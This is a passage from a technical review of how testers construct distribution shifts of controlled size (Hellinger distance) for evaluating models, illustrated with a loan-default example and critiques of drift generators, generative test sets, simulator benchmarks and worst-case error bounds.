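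The magnitude corresponds to the squared Hellinger distance. A magnitude of 0.5 is therefore a distance of about 0.71, and the lender's distance of 0.2 would be a magnitude of 0.04.

The preprint's formula for covariate shift has a different problem. It omits the square roots of the probabilities, which makes it a Euclidean distance divided by √2. Two sets of input probabilities drawn by the published recipe are typically about 0.15 apart by the printed formula and about 0.7 apart by the true Hellinger distance. To be 0.7 from a typical source by the printed formula, a new distribution would need over 90% of its probability in a single cell, and random draws would practically never produce one. The experiments are therefore unlikely to have used the printed formula, but the code that Webb and colleagues released is worth checking before anyone reuses the generator.

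For the true Hellinger distance, the target is easier to solve for than they say. Since the inputs are independent, the joint affinity is the product of five affinities. A joint affinity of 0.96 results if each input has an affinity of 0.96^(1/5), or 0.9919. For a single input with affinity A, a solution is

√q = A·√p + √(1 − A²)·u

where √p and √q are the lists of square roots of the old and new probabilities, and u is any list of numbers whose squares add up to 1 and whose products with the entries of √p add up to 0. The sum of the products of √p and √q is then exactly A, as required. If an entry of √q comes out negative, the tester chooses another u.

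Suppose the three possible values have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% for each of five inputs, and the tester chooses u to favour the last value. The probabilities become 43%, 26% and 31%, and making this change for all five inputs gives a joint distance of 0.2. Randomness is needed only to pick the direction of the shift.

Choosing the direction more carefully might also help explain why trees had an unexpectedly low final error after large covariate shifts. The affinity is smallest when one value has all the probability, so random draws far from the source tend to be concentrated on a few cells. A learner makes fewer errors when its inputs cover fewer cells, which could account for part of the lower error. Comparing streams with equally concentrated inputs would show how much.

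### Changing the inputs within a class

Conditional shift mirrors concept shift, with the roles of input and label exchanged, so the joint distance is

H² = Σ p(y) · H²(P(·|y), Q(·|y))

The weights must average 1 within each class, as in the tilt that Li and colleagues use in *TAFFY*.

Suppose the lender expects future defaulters to be poorer and repayers to stay as they are. Defaulters make up half the table, so H = 0.2 requires a squared distance of 0.08 among them. To reach it, the share of low-income borrowers among defaulters must rise from 60% to 92%. Low-income defaulters get a weight of 1.54, other defaulters 0.19 and all repayers 1.

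The tester could instead tilt both classes. Using the same τ for both moves defaulters and repayers in the same direction. Using opposite signs moves them either apart, making the classes easier to distinguish, or closer together, making them harder to distinguish. All of these shifts can have the same joint distance, so a report of a conditional shift should give the new distribution of each class as well as the joint distance.

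### Changing a mechanism and measuring afterwards

Many generators of shifting streams change the labelling rule without setting how far the new rule is from the old one. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (Komorniczak, 2026) reviews seven of them. SEA, one of the oldest, assigns the class by comparing the sum of two inputs with a threshold, and shifts by changing the threshold. AGRAWAL classifies loan applications using one of ten functions. In Komorniczak's experiments, four of the seven generators shift by restarting with a new random seed, so the size of the shift is random. Komorniczak cautions that such concepts may not reliably represent real data.

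The distance H would be easy to calculate for rules this simple. If two inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 10 and the threshold for their sum moves from 8 to 9, then 8.5% of rows change class, and H is √0.085, or about 0.29. Moving the threshold from 8 to 8.49 would give an H of about 0.2.

*CaDrift* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate generator. It uses a structural causal model, a network in which each variable is computed from its causes by its own function, usually with some noise. The tester shifts the stream by replacing one of these functions, moving the reference points that decide the class, or swapping two classes. Changing the distribution of a variable with no causes is meant to produce a covariate shift. Any change spreads to everything further down the network. The generator also makes successive rows depend on each other, as they do in most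 real streams.

Barboza and colleagues then observed that, in two small streams of 2,500 rows, the covariate shift caused no visible loss of classifier accuracy, while changes to the functions and swapped classes mostly did. They measured the shifts afterwards with the MMD between batches of the stream. The MMD varied considerably, whereas for older generators it generally stayed below 0.1. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because when successive rows resemble one another, two batches can differ even though nothing has shifted. Measuring a stream with the same dependence between rows but no shift would have shown how much of the MMD to subtract.

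Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) fixed this problem in the main experiments of *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* by removing the dependence between rows. They changed one part of the network every 2,000 rows, restoring the original before each new change. They tracked the MMD, the accuracy of a Hoeffding tree, and the KL divergence between the label probabilities of two logistic regressions, one fitted before the shift and one after.

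Changing the function that produces the label left the MMD of the inputs flat and raised the KL divergence, as a concept shift should. In theory, the MMD stays flat only if none of the inputs is an effect of the label. If the label is a disease that causes fever, for example, changing who gets the disease also changes how many patients have a fever. In the network that contained effects of the label, accuracy barely fell after such a change, because the tree could still predict the label from its effects. Cutting the link from the label to one of these effects made accuracy drop sharply.

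Measuring the change afterwards can show a concept shift where the design contains none. The KL divergence also rose when only the variables without causes changed, although every function in the network stayed the same. One likely reason is that logistic regression fits a straight line to a boundary that isn't straight, so the fit changes whenever the inputs move to a different part of the boundary.

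Barboza and colleagues conclude from these experiments that the harm depends on where in the network a shift occurs as well as its size. The role of the label's effects supports this. But they adjusted the functions at random without trying to make the changes equal in size, so some of the differences in harm between places in the network may be due to differences in size.

This approach produces shifts that have a cause, such as a new pricing rule or a failing sensor. The cause changes one mechanism, and the simulator computes the effects on the other variables, which testers have no good intuitions about. However, the approach doesn't let testers compare two mechanisms at the same distance.

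If only the function that generates one variable changes, and the rows are independent, all the other factors of the joint distribution cancel, as they do for a pure label shift. The squared Hellinger distance (H²) over all the variables is then the average, over the causes of the changed variable, of the squared distance between its old and new conditional distributions. In the second study by Barboza and colleagues, each row gets the class of its nearest reference point, without noise, so H² equals the share of rows that the old and new rules label differently. The tester could generate 100,000 rows, label each one by both rules, and move the reference points until the rules disagree on 4% of the rows, which gives a shift of exactly H = 0.2 for the simulated sample. If the model sees only some of the variables, the distance in its data can be smaller but not larger.

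The earlier formula for a moved mean also applies to a numerical variable with normal noise. A new function that always raises the variable by 0.57 standard deviations of its noise gives H = 0.2, however many other variables depend on it.

### Does an invented concept shift have a correct answer?

A covariate shift leaves the best prediction for each input unchanged, so it's fair to expect a fixed model to make it. An invented concept shift changes the best prediction without any sign of it in the inputs. For example, reversing 68% of the outcomes lowers the accuracy of the rule "low income means default, higher income means repayment" from 70% to 43%. A model trained on the new distribution would predict the opposite and be right 57% of the time. No one could have learned that from the old loans, so the drop in accuracy is not evidence against the rule.

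Testing a fixed model under a concept shift may not be necessary, because its accuracy follows from its predictions and the new conditional probabilities, both of which the tester already has. For example, in the generator of Webb and colleagues, the accuracy of a perfect model that stops learning at the shift falls by exactly the probability of the changed cells. The calculation can still be useful as a stress test. A lender may well want to know its losses if the odds of default multiply by 3.6, but the result reflects the lender's exposure to a recession much more than the quality of its model.

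Invented concept shifts are better suited to testing systems that can respond to them. Learners that receive labels after the shift can recover at different speeds, as the thirteen methods did. Drift detectors can signal a change early, late or not at all, and testers can score them only if they know when the change happened, which is rare in real data. Aguiar and Cano (2024) built a benchmark to study how the magnitude and locality of a concept shift affect its detection. Classifier accuracy is a poor measure of a detector's performance. Komorniczak cites earlier work by Bifet in which rebuilding a classifier at fixed intervals gave better accuracy than any of the detection methods compared.

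A fixed model's failure on such a test can also be informative if some of the inputs keep their relation to the label. In the coloured digits of Weber and colleagues, reversing the colours changes how colour relates to the label but not how shape does. The correct answer is still visible in the picture, so a model that loses accuracy was relying on colour. In the hospital example, a model that uses only the patient's age is unaffected by any change in testing policy. It may be worse overall because it ignores the test results, but it shows that a stable prediction was possible.

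Before constructing a concept shift for a fixed model, the tester should name the inputs whose relation to the label will stay the same and measure how well a model trained on those inputs alone performs. If that model does no better than guessing, the fixed model could not have been expected to predict the labels correctly after the shift. Only studies of real data can establish how often concept shifts occur in practice and what kinds occur.

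## How are shifts built towards inputs that are rare or absent in the training data?

Weighting, selecting and relabelling all start from loans the lender already has, so their estimates are imprecise for groups with few rows, and they can't test groups with none, such as the students without income. For such inputs, the tester needs another source of rows. A generative model can learn the source distribution and sample new rows from it, and a physical simulator can calculate them. The tester can also withhold real rows from training, so that inputs common in the records are absent from the model's training data.

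### Generating rows for rare groups

*Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* presents 3S, a method for generating shifted test tables. It has five steps:

1. Train a conditional generative model on the real test set. Given values for some columns, the generator fills in the others.
2. Choose a new distribution for one or more columns.
3. Draw values for those columns from the new distribution.
4. Let the generator fill in the other columns, including the label unless it is one of the chosen columns.
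5. Score the model on the result.

The shifted density is

q(x) = q(chosen columns) · p(other columns | chosen columns)

Weighting rows by the chosen columns has the same target distribution, Q. With a perfect generator, the joint Hellinger distance would therefore equal the Hellinger distance between the old and new distributions of the chosen columns. 3S shifts a numerical column by adding a constant and a yes/no column by changing its log-odds. If the lender chose the default column, changing the log-odds by 1.20 would give the earlier shift to 76.9% defaults.

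A generator trained on the test set adds no information to it, but generated rows can still give better estimates for a small group than the group's real rows because the generator pools data across groups. Suppose only 20 of 10,000 borrowers had missed three payments. The generator can learn from the other 9,980 how income relates to default and apply that relation to the 20. This works if the relation is similar in the small group; otherwise, the estimates mislead the tester.

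The study tested 3S by comparing its accuracy estimates with those from a much larger set of real rows. On subgroups defined by two features, such as young women, the average error was 11.9 percentage points for 3S and 20.3 for the real test rows. The study then shifted single features in five datasets. On census records, the average error was 2.6 points for 3S, 5.9 for a simpler method that moves the mean of the real data, and 15.9 for rejection sampling from the real test rows. Rejection sampling's average error ranged from 15.9 to 25.1 points across the five datasets.

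These errors seem too large to result from a shortage of rows. On the census records, rejection sampling was off by 17.9 points even for the mildest shifts, those that left the feature's mean between its first and third quartiles. For a normally distributed feature, this includes every shift up to H = 0.235. If the model is right 80% of the time, sampling noise alone causes errors that large only when an estimate is based on about three rows. Even a shift of H = 0.235 would leave over 1,300 effective rows from a test set of 2,100, the size used in the subgroup experiments. A likelier cause is error in the density ratio, which the study estimated with a smoothing method. According to its appendix, the test set alone was too small for a good density estimate. 3S should have a much smaller advantage when a tester calculates exact weights.

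The study's largest shifts are a problem because they moved features by up to their whole range, which puts part of Q where there are few or no real people. The oracle consisted of real rows selected by rejection sampling, so it could not contain anyone outside the observed range.

### Generator error as an unplanned shift

A generator never reproduces P(other columns | chosen columns) exactly, and its errors add a second shift to the planned one. Label errors are especially harmful because the tester then marks correct predictions as wrong.

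The study measured this effect by generating census records without any planned shift and estimating a model's accuracy for five racial groups. It compared three generators: CTGAN, which trains one network to produce rows that another can't distinguish from real ones; a normalising flow, which uses an invertible network to turn random noise into rows; and TVAE, which compresses rows into a code and then decodes them. The third column below gives the calculated average error expected from the real rows alone, for a model that is right 80% of the time. All errors are in percentage points.

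| Group's share of the records | Real test rows | Expected error, real rows | Error, CTGAN | Error, normalising flow | Error, TVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 1,800 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 16.3 | 25.9 |
| 9% | 190 | 2.3 | 17.6 | 26.4 | 35.4 |
| 3% | 63 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 20.5 | 24.1 |
| 1% | 21 | 7.0 | 1.1 | 27.1 | 33.0 |
| 1% | 21 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 26.0 | 37.7 |

CTGAN clearly beats the real rows in the two smallest groups, but it is far worse in the group that makes up 9% of the records. The other two generators are worse than the real rows in every group. By the same calculation, a generator with an error of 3 points is worth using for groups of fewer than about 110 real rows, and one with an error of 17.6 points only for groups of three or fewer.

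3S can train several generators from different random starting points and use the spread of their estimates to measure uncertainty. Intervals from five or ten generators contained the true accuracy more often than bootstrap intervals from the real rows did. For groups of fewer than ten rows, however, the intervals spanned 10 to 20 points. The spread also doesn't measure error that all the generators share. CTGAN's error of 17.6 points varied by only about 0.3, so an ensemble of such generators would probably produce similar but wrong estimates.

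The study recommends choosing the generator whose output is closest to held-out real rows. CTGAN was the closest, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.03, compared with 0.09 for the normalising flow. This divergence is the average KL divergence of two distributions from their even mixture. With natural logarithms, it lies between 0.69 H² and H², where H is the Hellinger distance. If 0.03 refers to whole rows, CTGAN's output was at a Hellinger distance of 0.17 to 0.21 from the real data, which is about the size of the lender's planned shift. By the triangle inequality, a planned shift of 0.2 combined with a generator error of 0.2 can produce data anywhere between 0 and 0.4 from the source.

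A generated but unshifted test set shows the generator's error. Suppose the lender's model is right 80% of the time on real loans, 76% on generated unshifted loans and 71% on generated shifted loans. The five-point drop between the two generated sets is a better estimate of the shift's effect than the nine-point drop from real loans, which includes four points lost before any shift.

That estimate assumes that the generator is equally wrong before and after the shift, which is doubtful for a shift towards rare rows. The squared distance between the intended and generated distributions is

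Σ q(c) · h²(c)

where c runs over the values of the chosen column and h(c) is the generator's error within each value. A shift towards poorly learned groups gives their errors more weight. Take the earlier tilt towards missed payments, and suppose that h² is 0.01 for borrowers with no or one missed payment, 0.02 for two and 0.10 for three. The generator's distance from its target is then 0.12 without the shift and 0.17 with it. The generated table is 0.24 from the source instead of the planned 0.20.

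It is therefore better to compare real and generated rows within each group that has enough real rows. This comparison may also show that a generator is unnecessary. When the chosen column has only a few values, the expected accuracy after the shift is the average of the group accuracies, weighted by each group's new share of the rows. The lender has 500 borrowers with three missed payments, enough to measure the model's accuracy on them to within about 3.5 percentage points. The lender would need generated rows only for much smaller groups.

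The unshifted control doesn't help for students who have no income, because there are no real students like this to compare with. A generator can produce a row with zero income, but the default label in that row is the generator's extrapolation. Testing the model against that label would only show whether the model and the generator extrapolate in the same way.

### Regions of a generator's latent space

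A test on absent inputs needs correctly labelled examples and a way to measure the size of the shift. The Hellinger distance can't measure it when the training and test data share no inputs, because the distance is then always 1. Friedman and Chowers addressed both problems by generating the training data as well as the test data. The generator produces images from its whole latent space, and the tester trains the classifier only on images from part of that space.

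They used a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps. In the deterministic version that they chose, each latent code and class label always give the same image. One set of images imitates CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and another imitates ten classes of the larger collection ImageNet. For the CIFAR-10 imitation, a latent code has 3,072 numbers, one for each colour value in the picture. They constructed three types of shift:

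- In the extend shift, the training codes come from half of a sphere around a fixed random direction. The test codes come from a region that reaches beyond that half by a chosen angle.
- In the overlap shift, the test region is also half a sphere, rotated away from the training half by a chosen angle.
- In the truncation shift, the training codes follow a normal distribution with a variance below 1, and the test codes follow normal distributions with larger variances.

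They define the intensity of a shift as

1 − |training support ∩ shifted support| / |shifted support|

where the bars denote volume. Rotating a half-sphere by 30 degrees leaves a sixth of it outside the original half, so the intensity is 0.17. If codes are spread evenly over two regions of equal volume, the intensity equals H², and a rotation of 7.2 degrees would give H = 0.2.

In 3,072 dimensions, the sampling recipe in their appendix puts nearly all the codes in a thin band of the half-sphere instead of spreading them evenly. The recipe draws a random direction and takes the point halfway between it and the fixed direction. With so many dimensions, nearly every random direction is within two or three degrees of a right angle to the fixed one, so the halfway points lie almost exactly 45 degrees from the fixed direction.

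For the overlap shift, the affinity between two such bands, rotated by an angle θ, is approximately

cos(θ/2)^3070

The Hellinger distance reaches 0.2 at a rotation of 0.6 degrees and exceeds 0.99 at 6 degrees. Evenly filled half-spheres would be only 0.18 apart at 6 degrees. The truncation shift is just as sensitive, since increasing the standard deviation of the codes by 0.7% gives H = 0.2 and increasing it by 5% gives 0.92. If Friedman and Chowers followed this recipe, nearly all of their shifts were to absent inputs, even where their diagrams show a large overlap. (The printed formula for the extend shift also runs backwards. At the largest angle, it returns the fixed direction for every draw.)

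This is a reason to rely on their other measure, the average distance from each test image to its nearest training image, which keeps growing after the overlap has vanished. However, this distance depends on the number of training images, and it is above zero even for an unshifted test set, so the tester should report that baseline. Friedman and Chowers also point out that two pictures of very similar objects can have very different pixel values.

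### What the classifiers lost

Accuracy fell as intensity grew for all the classifiers and all three types of shift, although the images looked much alike to the human eye. The truncation shift seemed to reduce accuracy the most. As mentioned earlier, accuracy falls roughly linearly with nearest-neighbour distance, and Friedman and Chowers call the slope of this line a model's robustness slope. A slope of zero means the shift does not reduce accuracy.

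Training with RandAugment, which randomly distorts the training images, flattened the slope and raised accuracy on unshifted images for every model tested on the extend shift. Accuracy still fell by around ten points under the shift. Friedman and Chowers suggest that distorted images enlarge the support of the training data and so reduce the effective shift. If so, the improvement is partly due to a smaller shift. Measuring the nearest-neighbour distance to the distorted training images instead of the originals would help to show how much.

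They compared architectures on the overlap shift. ResNet20, a convolutional network, was more robust than a support vector machine and two networks with fewer built-in assumptions about images (a vision transformer and MLP-Mixer). Convolution assumes that the same small filters are useful across the whole picture, which suits images. Doubling the training set made practically no difference, but the additional images came from the same narrow region as the rest, so this result provides little evidence about whether more varied data would help.

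### Do the overlap and the labels survive generation?

Friedman and Chowers assume that the generator is injective, so different codes always give different images. This is plausible for a deterministic diffusion model, apart from numerical error and the rounding of colour values. But injectivity doesn't guarantee, as they infer, that the relative overlap of two regions is the same in the images as in the latent space. If training codes run from 0 to 1, test codes run from 0.5 to 1.5, and the generator squares each code, half of the test range lies outside the training range before squaring and 62.5% afterwards. An injective generator can therefore change the intensity, even though it preserves the Hellinger distance.

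They also assume that each image still shows the class that they asked the generator to draw, which serves as its label. If the generator draws a poor cat at the edge of the latent space, calling it a dog counts as an error, although a person might agree with the classifier. The risk is real, since Friedman and Chowers typically left out the most extreme truncation setting for the ImageNet imitation because the images had strong artefacts.

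As mentioned earlier, training on the generator's whole range removed the loss of accuracy, so the labels in the shifted regions are at least predictable from the images. This is only a partial check on the labels, because a classifier can also learn labels that are consistently wrong. If the generator gave all its cats in one region the faces of dogs, a classifier trained there would learn to call them cats. A stronger check would be to have people label a sample of images at each intensity without seeing the requested class.

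### Simulators that calculate the labels

For some problems, known equations determine the correct output, so a solver can label inputs that no training set contains. *SIMSHIFT* (Setinek, Galletti and colleagues, 2026) uses this to test neural surrogates, networks trained to imitate slow engineering simulations. Its four tasks, each with between 512 and 5,000 simulations, are rolling hot steel, forming sheet metal, calculating the stress in an electric motor's rotor, and cooling electronics with a heatsink.

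Engineers identified the most important input parameter for each task. Setinek and colleagues then split its range into non-overlapping source and target parts, with easy, medium and hard versions. The solver's rules stay the same, so this is a covariate shift. The shift doesn't depend on a learned generator, although the simulation may still differ from a real steel mill.

The Hellinger distance between the source and target inputs is 1 in every version. To check the grading, Setinek and colleagues used the proxy A-distance, which measures how well a classifier can tell source outputs from target outputs. It is usually defined as 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the classifier's error rate, so it runs from 0 for guessing to 2 for perfect separation. For the medium shift, the table below gives these distances and the normalised errors of two surrogates, PointNet and Transolver, trained only on source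 data.

| Task | Proxy A-distance (easy, medium, hard) | PointNet error, source to target | Transolver error, source to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot rolling | 1.47, 1.77, 1.79 | 0.035 to 0.305 | 0.028 to 0.939 |
| Sheet metal forming | 0.62, 0.93, 1.12 | 0.104 to 0.152 | 0.067 to 0.072 |
| Electric motor | 0.21, 0.31, 0.42 | 0.188 to 0.266 | 0.059 to 0.057 |
| Heatsink | 0.77, 1.77, 2.00 | 0.428 to 0.490 | 0.225 to 0.560 |

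The distance rises with difficulty in every task, but the difficulty levels are not directly comparable across tasks. The hard shift for the motor is smaller than the easy shift for any other task. In hot rolling, the medium and hard shifts are almost the same size by this measure.

Setinek and colleagues observe that tasks with larger distances had larger gaps between source and target error, but this holds only roughly. The medium shifts in hot rolling and the heatsink have nearly the same distance, yet PointNet's error grew almost ninefold in hot rolling and by only 14% for the heatsink. One reason may be that the proxy measures how easily a classifier separates the outputs, not how hard they are to predict. The proxy also depends on the classifier, much as the MMD depends on its kernel. If different inputs give different outputs, a perfect classifier would give a distance of 2 for every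 split in the table.

They report errors at all three levels only for PointNet in hot rolling, where the error rose from easy to medium to hard. They mainly studied domain adaptation, which here means using unlabelled target inputs during training. The best adaptation methods lowered the average target error in every task, but did not lower every error that engineers care about. In sheet metal forming, the best model's average error fell from 0.072 to 0.055, while its error in the stress along the centre line rose from 0.032 to 0.132.

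### Withholding real scenes

The tester can also remove some inputs from the training data, which requires no generator or simulator and keeps the real labels. Navarro and colleagues built their driving benchmark this way. They split about 45,000 scenes of recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in three ways, each time using 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing.

The first benchmark withholds the scenes with the most road users that human annotators judged irrelevant to the self-driving car's behaviour. The second withholds the scenes with the highest safety-relevance scores. For the third, Navarro and colleagues turn each road map into a graph, group similar graphs and withhold the groups that are most distinct from the rest.

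They trained five models to predict where road users will go. The table gives the average change from the validation scenes to the test scenes. The position error is the distance between the actual final position and the nearest of six predictions.

| Withheld scenes | Position error | Collision rate of the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Random (no shift) | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| Many background road users | +21% | −22% |
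| High safety relevance | +11% | +26% |
| Unusual road layouts | +13% | −5% |

The metric affects which shift looks worst. The fall in collisions in the first benchmark may be an artefact, because Navarro and colleagues also remove the background road users from the test scenes. The test therefore combines two changes, crowded scenes and missing road users. Scoring the same scenes with all road users left in would separate their effects.

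The unusual road layouts were mostly straight roads with few crossings. A simple reference model, which uses no information about the map or other road users, had a position error 4.6% lower there than on the validation scenes, while the error of AutoBot, one of the learned models, was 37% higher. These withheld scenes were probably easier than the validation scenes. If so, comparing the two understates how much the shift increased the learned models' errors.

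Navarro and colleagues score each model's quality against the reference model and its stability against its own performance without a shift. Wayformer, another learned model, had the highest quality score, but the reference model had the highest stability score, about 1.03. A small loss of accuracy alone is poor evidence of robustness, because a weak model has little accuracy to lose.

Each benchmark has only one level of shift, so none of them can show whether errors grow steadily as the shift increases. A graded version could have models train on the 70% of scenes with the lowest scores, then test them separately on each of the three remaining tenths, from lowest to highest scores. Each test set would be further from the same training set than the one before.

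### From soft to hard splits

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compares a random split, a soft shift with overlapping inputs and a hard shift on the same data. It tests 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. Each method predicts an interval meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. Each split follows a variable that matters in use, such as the age of concrete or the air temperature at a power plant.

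For the soft shift, they assign each row to the source with probability

1/(1 + exp(1.5z))

where z is the standardised split variable, and the remaining rows form the target. Dividing the probability of landing in the target by the probability of landing in the source gives a density ratio proportional to exp(1.5z). The target is therefore an exponential tilt of the source with τ = 1.5, and the tester knows the weights exactly. Lawal and colleagues don't convert this coefficient into a distance. For a normally distributed split variable, the source and target would be at H = 0.42, and a coefficient of about 0.6 would give the lender's 0.2.

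In five datasets, the hard shift puts all rows below a threshold in the source and all rows above it in the target. For example, the models learn from concrete up to 28 days old and predict the strength of older concrete. In the other two datasets, the inputs overlap widely but their relation to the output changes. In one, the target has jet engines with a new kind of fault, and in the other, it has data from an air-quality sensor's first winter.

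Eleven of the methods always give an interval. On average, their intervals contained the true value in 93% of cases after the random split, 89% after the soft shift and 56% after the hard shift. The averages hide large differences:

- Under the soft shift, most methods covered their worst subgroup 5 to 10 points less often than the average case. In three datasets, the subgroups were ranges of the split variable, so the loss was concentrated furthest from the source.
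- Under the hard shift, coverage was 46% in the five datasets with absent inputs and 81% in the two with a changed relation.
- The typical prediction error grew 1.4-fold for the power plant and 70-fold for the water resistance of yachts, although both shifts count as hard and have H = 1.

The methods failed in different ways. Heating demand rises with a building's window area, but two tree-based methods predicted the same demand at 40% glazing as at 25%, the highest value in their training data. A tree model repeats its outermost prediction for any input beyond the training range, and its intervals don't move either. For heating demand, the tree-based methods' intervals contained the true value at most 4% of the time. Gaussian processes, which predict from the similarity between inputs, give wider intervals for inputs farther from the training data. On a ship-turbine dataset, one version's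 intervals covered every case but were twice as wide as the full range of true values, too wide to be useful.

The twelfth method weights its calibration rows by an estimated density ratio and abstains when the weighted rows can't support a finite interval. Under the soft shift, it covered 95% of the cases where it gave an interval. Under the hard shift, it abstained 98% of the time in the five datasets with absent inputs. Using the exact weights under the soft shift raised the abstention rate slightly, from 26% to 28%, so the abstentions were caused by the small effective sample rather than by poor weight estimates.

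When Lawal and colleagues chose settings on source data, improvements there correlated with improvements under the random split and the soft shift (rank correlations of 0.33 and 0.40), but hardly at all with improvements under the hard shift (0.04). Tuning on data from P can therefore improve a model on mildly shifted data without making it more reliable on inputs absent from the training data.

### Size has two parts when inputs are absent

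| Method or study | What sets the size | Hellinger distance from the training or source data | Performance as the shift grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3S | change in a feature's mean or log-odds | depends on the chosen change and the generator's error | the study tested the accuracy of the estimates, not the rate of decline |
| Friedman and Chowers | angle or variance of latent codes | near 1 beyond a few degrees, by the printed recipe | fell roughly in line with nearest-neighbour distance |
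| Setinek and colleagues | range of the main input parameter | 1 at every level | error rose over three levels in the one task reported |
| Navarro and colleagues | scenes withheld by trait | 1 on a trait split by a threshold | only one level |
| Lawal and colleagues | random, soft or hard split | 0, about 0.42, and 1 for absent inputs | average coverage of 93%, 89% and 56% |

Only Friedman and Chowers test enough levels to show the shape of a decline, and their straight line depends on measuring size in pixels. Lawal and colleagues' averages fall slowly while the inputs overlap with the training data and sharply once they don't. Their three levels are too few to show whether the sharp fall begins at the edge of the training data or some way beyond it.

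Shifts towards inputs absent from the training data can differ in the share of rows that are new and in how far those rows lie from the training data. The Hellinger distance measures only the share, so it is the same whether the new applicants earn slightly less than the lowest-earning borrower in the training data or nothing at all. The tester can calculate the effect of the share, as for any mixture, but needs an experiment to measure the effect of the new rows' distance from the training data.

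The lender could run such an experiment if its records contained exact incomes. It would withhold all borrowers earning less than, say, 10,000 euros, train a model on the rest, and test it separately on borrowers just below the threshold, further below it, and near the bottom of the recorded range. A second model, trained on borrowers of all incomes and tested on different borrowers from the same groups, would show how predictable each group is. The gap between the two models in each group measures how much performance drops when such borrowers are missing from the training data. This tests the lender's way of training models, not the model it already uses, and the students without income would still fall below the lowest group tested.

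## How differently can a model perform under two shifts of the same size?

Suppose the lender's current model, which uses every column in its records, misclassifies 2% of defaults and 8% of repaid loans, for an error rate of 5% on the source data. A label shift of H = 0.2 moves the default share to 76.9% or 23.1% but doesn't change the error rate within each class. The overall error rate falls to 0.769 × 2% + 0.231 × 8% = 3.4% if defaults increase and rises to 6.6% if they decrease. These average 5.0%, so a tester who averaged over both directions would find no effect.

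Other shifts of the same size can raise the error rate far more. The next table gives the model's lowest and highest possible error rates within a distance of 0.2. The income row assumes that the model misclassifies 8% of low-income borrowers and 3% of the others.

| Shifts allowed, up to H = 0.2 | Lowest error | Highest error |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 3.4% | 6.6% |
| Covariate shift in the share of low-income borrowers | 3.8% | 6.4% |
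| Any conditional shift (default share stays at 50%) | 0% | 23.3% |
| Any shift at all | 0% | 23.8% |

Deleting every misclassified loan brings the error rate to zero. This removes 5% of the table, a shift of only 0.16. Holding the default share at 50% barely lowers the highest error rate a tester can produce, because the tester can still favour the misclassified loans within each class.

### The worst error within a given distance

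Let ε be the error rate under P, e the error rate under Q, and ρ the greatest distance allowed. Sort all cases into two groups, misclassified and correctly classified. Merging cases into groups never raises the Hellinger distance, so the affinity between the two-group distributions is at least 1 − ρ²:

√(εe) + √((1 − ε)(1 − e)) ≥ 1 − ρ²

Now write ε as sin²a and e as sin²b, with both angles between 0° and 90°. The left side becomes sin a · sin b + cos a · cos b, which is cos(b − a). The angle b can therefore exceed a by at most arccos(1 − ρ²), and

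e ≤ sin²(arcsin√ε + arccos(1 − ρ²))

For the lender, the two angles are 12.9° and 16.3°, which add up to 29.2°, and the squared sine of that sum is 0.238. If the sum passes 90°, an error rate of 100% is possible. For a model with a source error of 5%, this happens when H exceeds 0.88.

The tester can reach this limit by giving each misclassified loan a weight of 0.238/0.05 = 4.75 and every other loan a weight of 0.762/0.95 = 0.80. All loans within a group then have the same weight, so merging them loses nothing and the inequality becomes an equality. This is the same calculation that raised a class from 5% to 23.8% of a table, with "misclassified" as the class.

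Weber and colleagues reached the bound by another route. They treat √p, √q and the loss times √p as three vectors, and use the fact that the matrix of their inner products can't have a negative determinant. For classification error, their bound is

ε + 2(1 − ρ²)√(ρ²(2 − ρ²)) · √(ε(1 − ε)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2ε)

To see that the two formulas agree, let φ = arccos(1 − ρ²). Then cos φ = 1 − ρ² and sin²φ = ρ²(2 − ρ²). Expanding the sine of the sum gives

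sin²(a + φ) = ε cos²φ + 2√(ε(1 − ε)) · sin φ cos φ + (1 − ε) sin²φ

Replacing cos²φ with 1 − sin²φ and collecting terms gives their expression. They require ρ² ≤ 1 − √ε, which is the condition that the angle doesn't pass 90°. For the lender, the three terms are 5.0, 11.7 and 7.1 percentage points. The middle term is roughly proportional to ρ when ρ is small, so even slight shifts can matter:

| Distance | Worst error from 0% | from 1% | from 5% | from 20% |
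|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 2.9% | 8.5% | 25.9% |
| 0.1 | 2.0% | 5.7% | 12.9% | 32.4% |
| 0.2 | 7.8% | 14.0% | 23.8% | 46.2% |
| 0.4 | 29.4% | 38.9% | 51.4% | 74.1% |

The derivation doesn't assume that P and Q have the same support, so the bound also covers borrowers missing from the records. If such borrowers, say students without income, made up 7.84% of the shifted table and the model got every one of them wrong, its error rate would be 12.4%. This shift also has H = 0.2, but it raises the error rate less than a shift of the same size that increases the share of borrowers the model already gets wrong.

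The bound depends on the true error rate under P, which the lender can only estimate from its loans. Weber and colleagues add an allowance for sampling error so that their bounds hold with 99% confidence. Their combined formula, as printed, seems to omit the uncertainty of the average loss, because at ρ = 0 it returns the sample average with no allowance. Inserting their limits for the mean and the variance separately avoids this and raises the lender's bound from 23.8% to 26.9%. For classification error, a tester can get a tighter bound of 24.8% by using a binomial confidence limit, which puts the source error below about 5.5%.

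The same theorem applies to any loss with a known maximum and requires only the loss's mean and variance under P. It also applies to the area under the ROC curve, which is defined on pairs of rows, one from each class. If the inputs of each class shift by at most 0.2, the pair shifts by at most 0.28, so the tester uses 0.28 as the distance.

If any shift of a given size is allowed, two models with an error rate of 5% have the same worst case, whatever kinds of mistakes they make. An unrestricted worst case therefore ranks classifiers exactly as an ordinary accuracy test does. To find differences in robustness between equally accurate models, the tester has to restrict the shifts.

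### Why sampled errors stay well below the bound

Weber and colleagues compared their bounds with the errors of an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and a language model on Yelp reviews under the 100,000 random class distributions described earlier. The errors fell between the lower and upper bounds, with a clear gap. They explain the gap by noting that random draws may miss the worst class distribution, and that the bound covers every shift of a given size while the test includes only label shifts.

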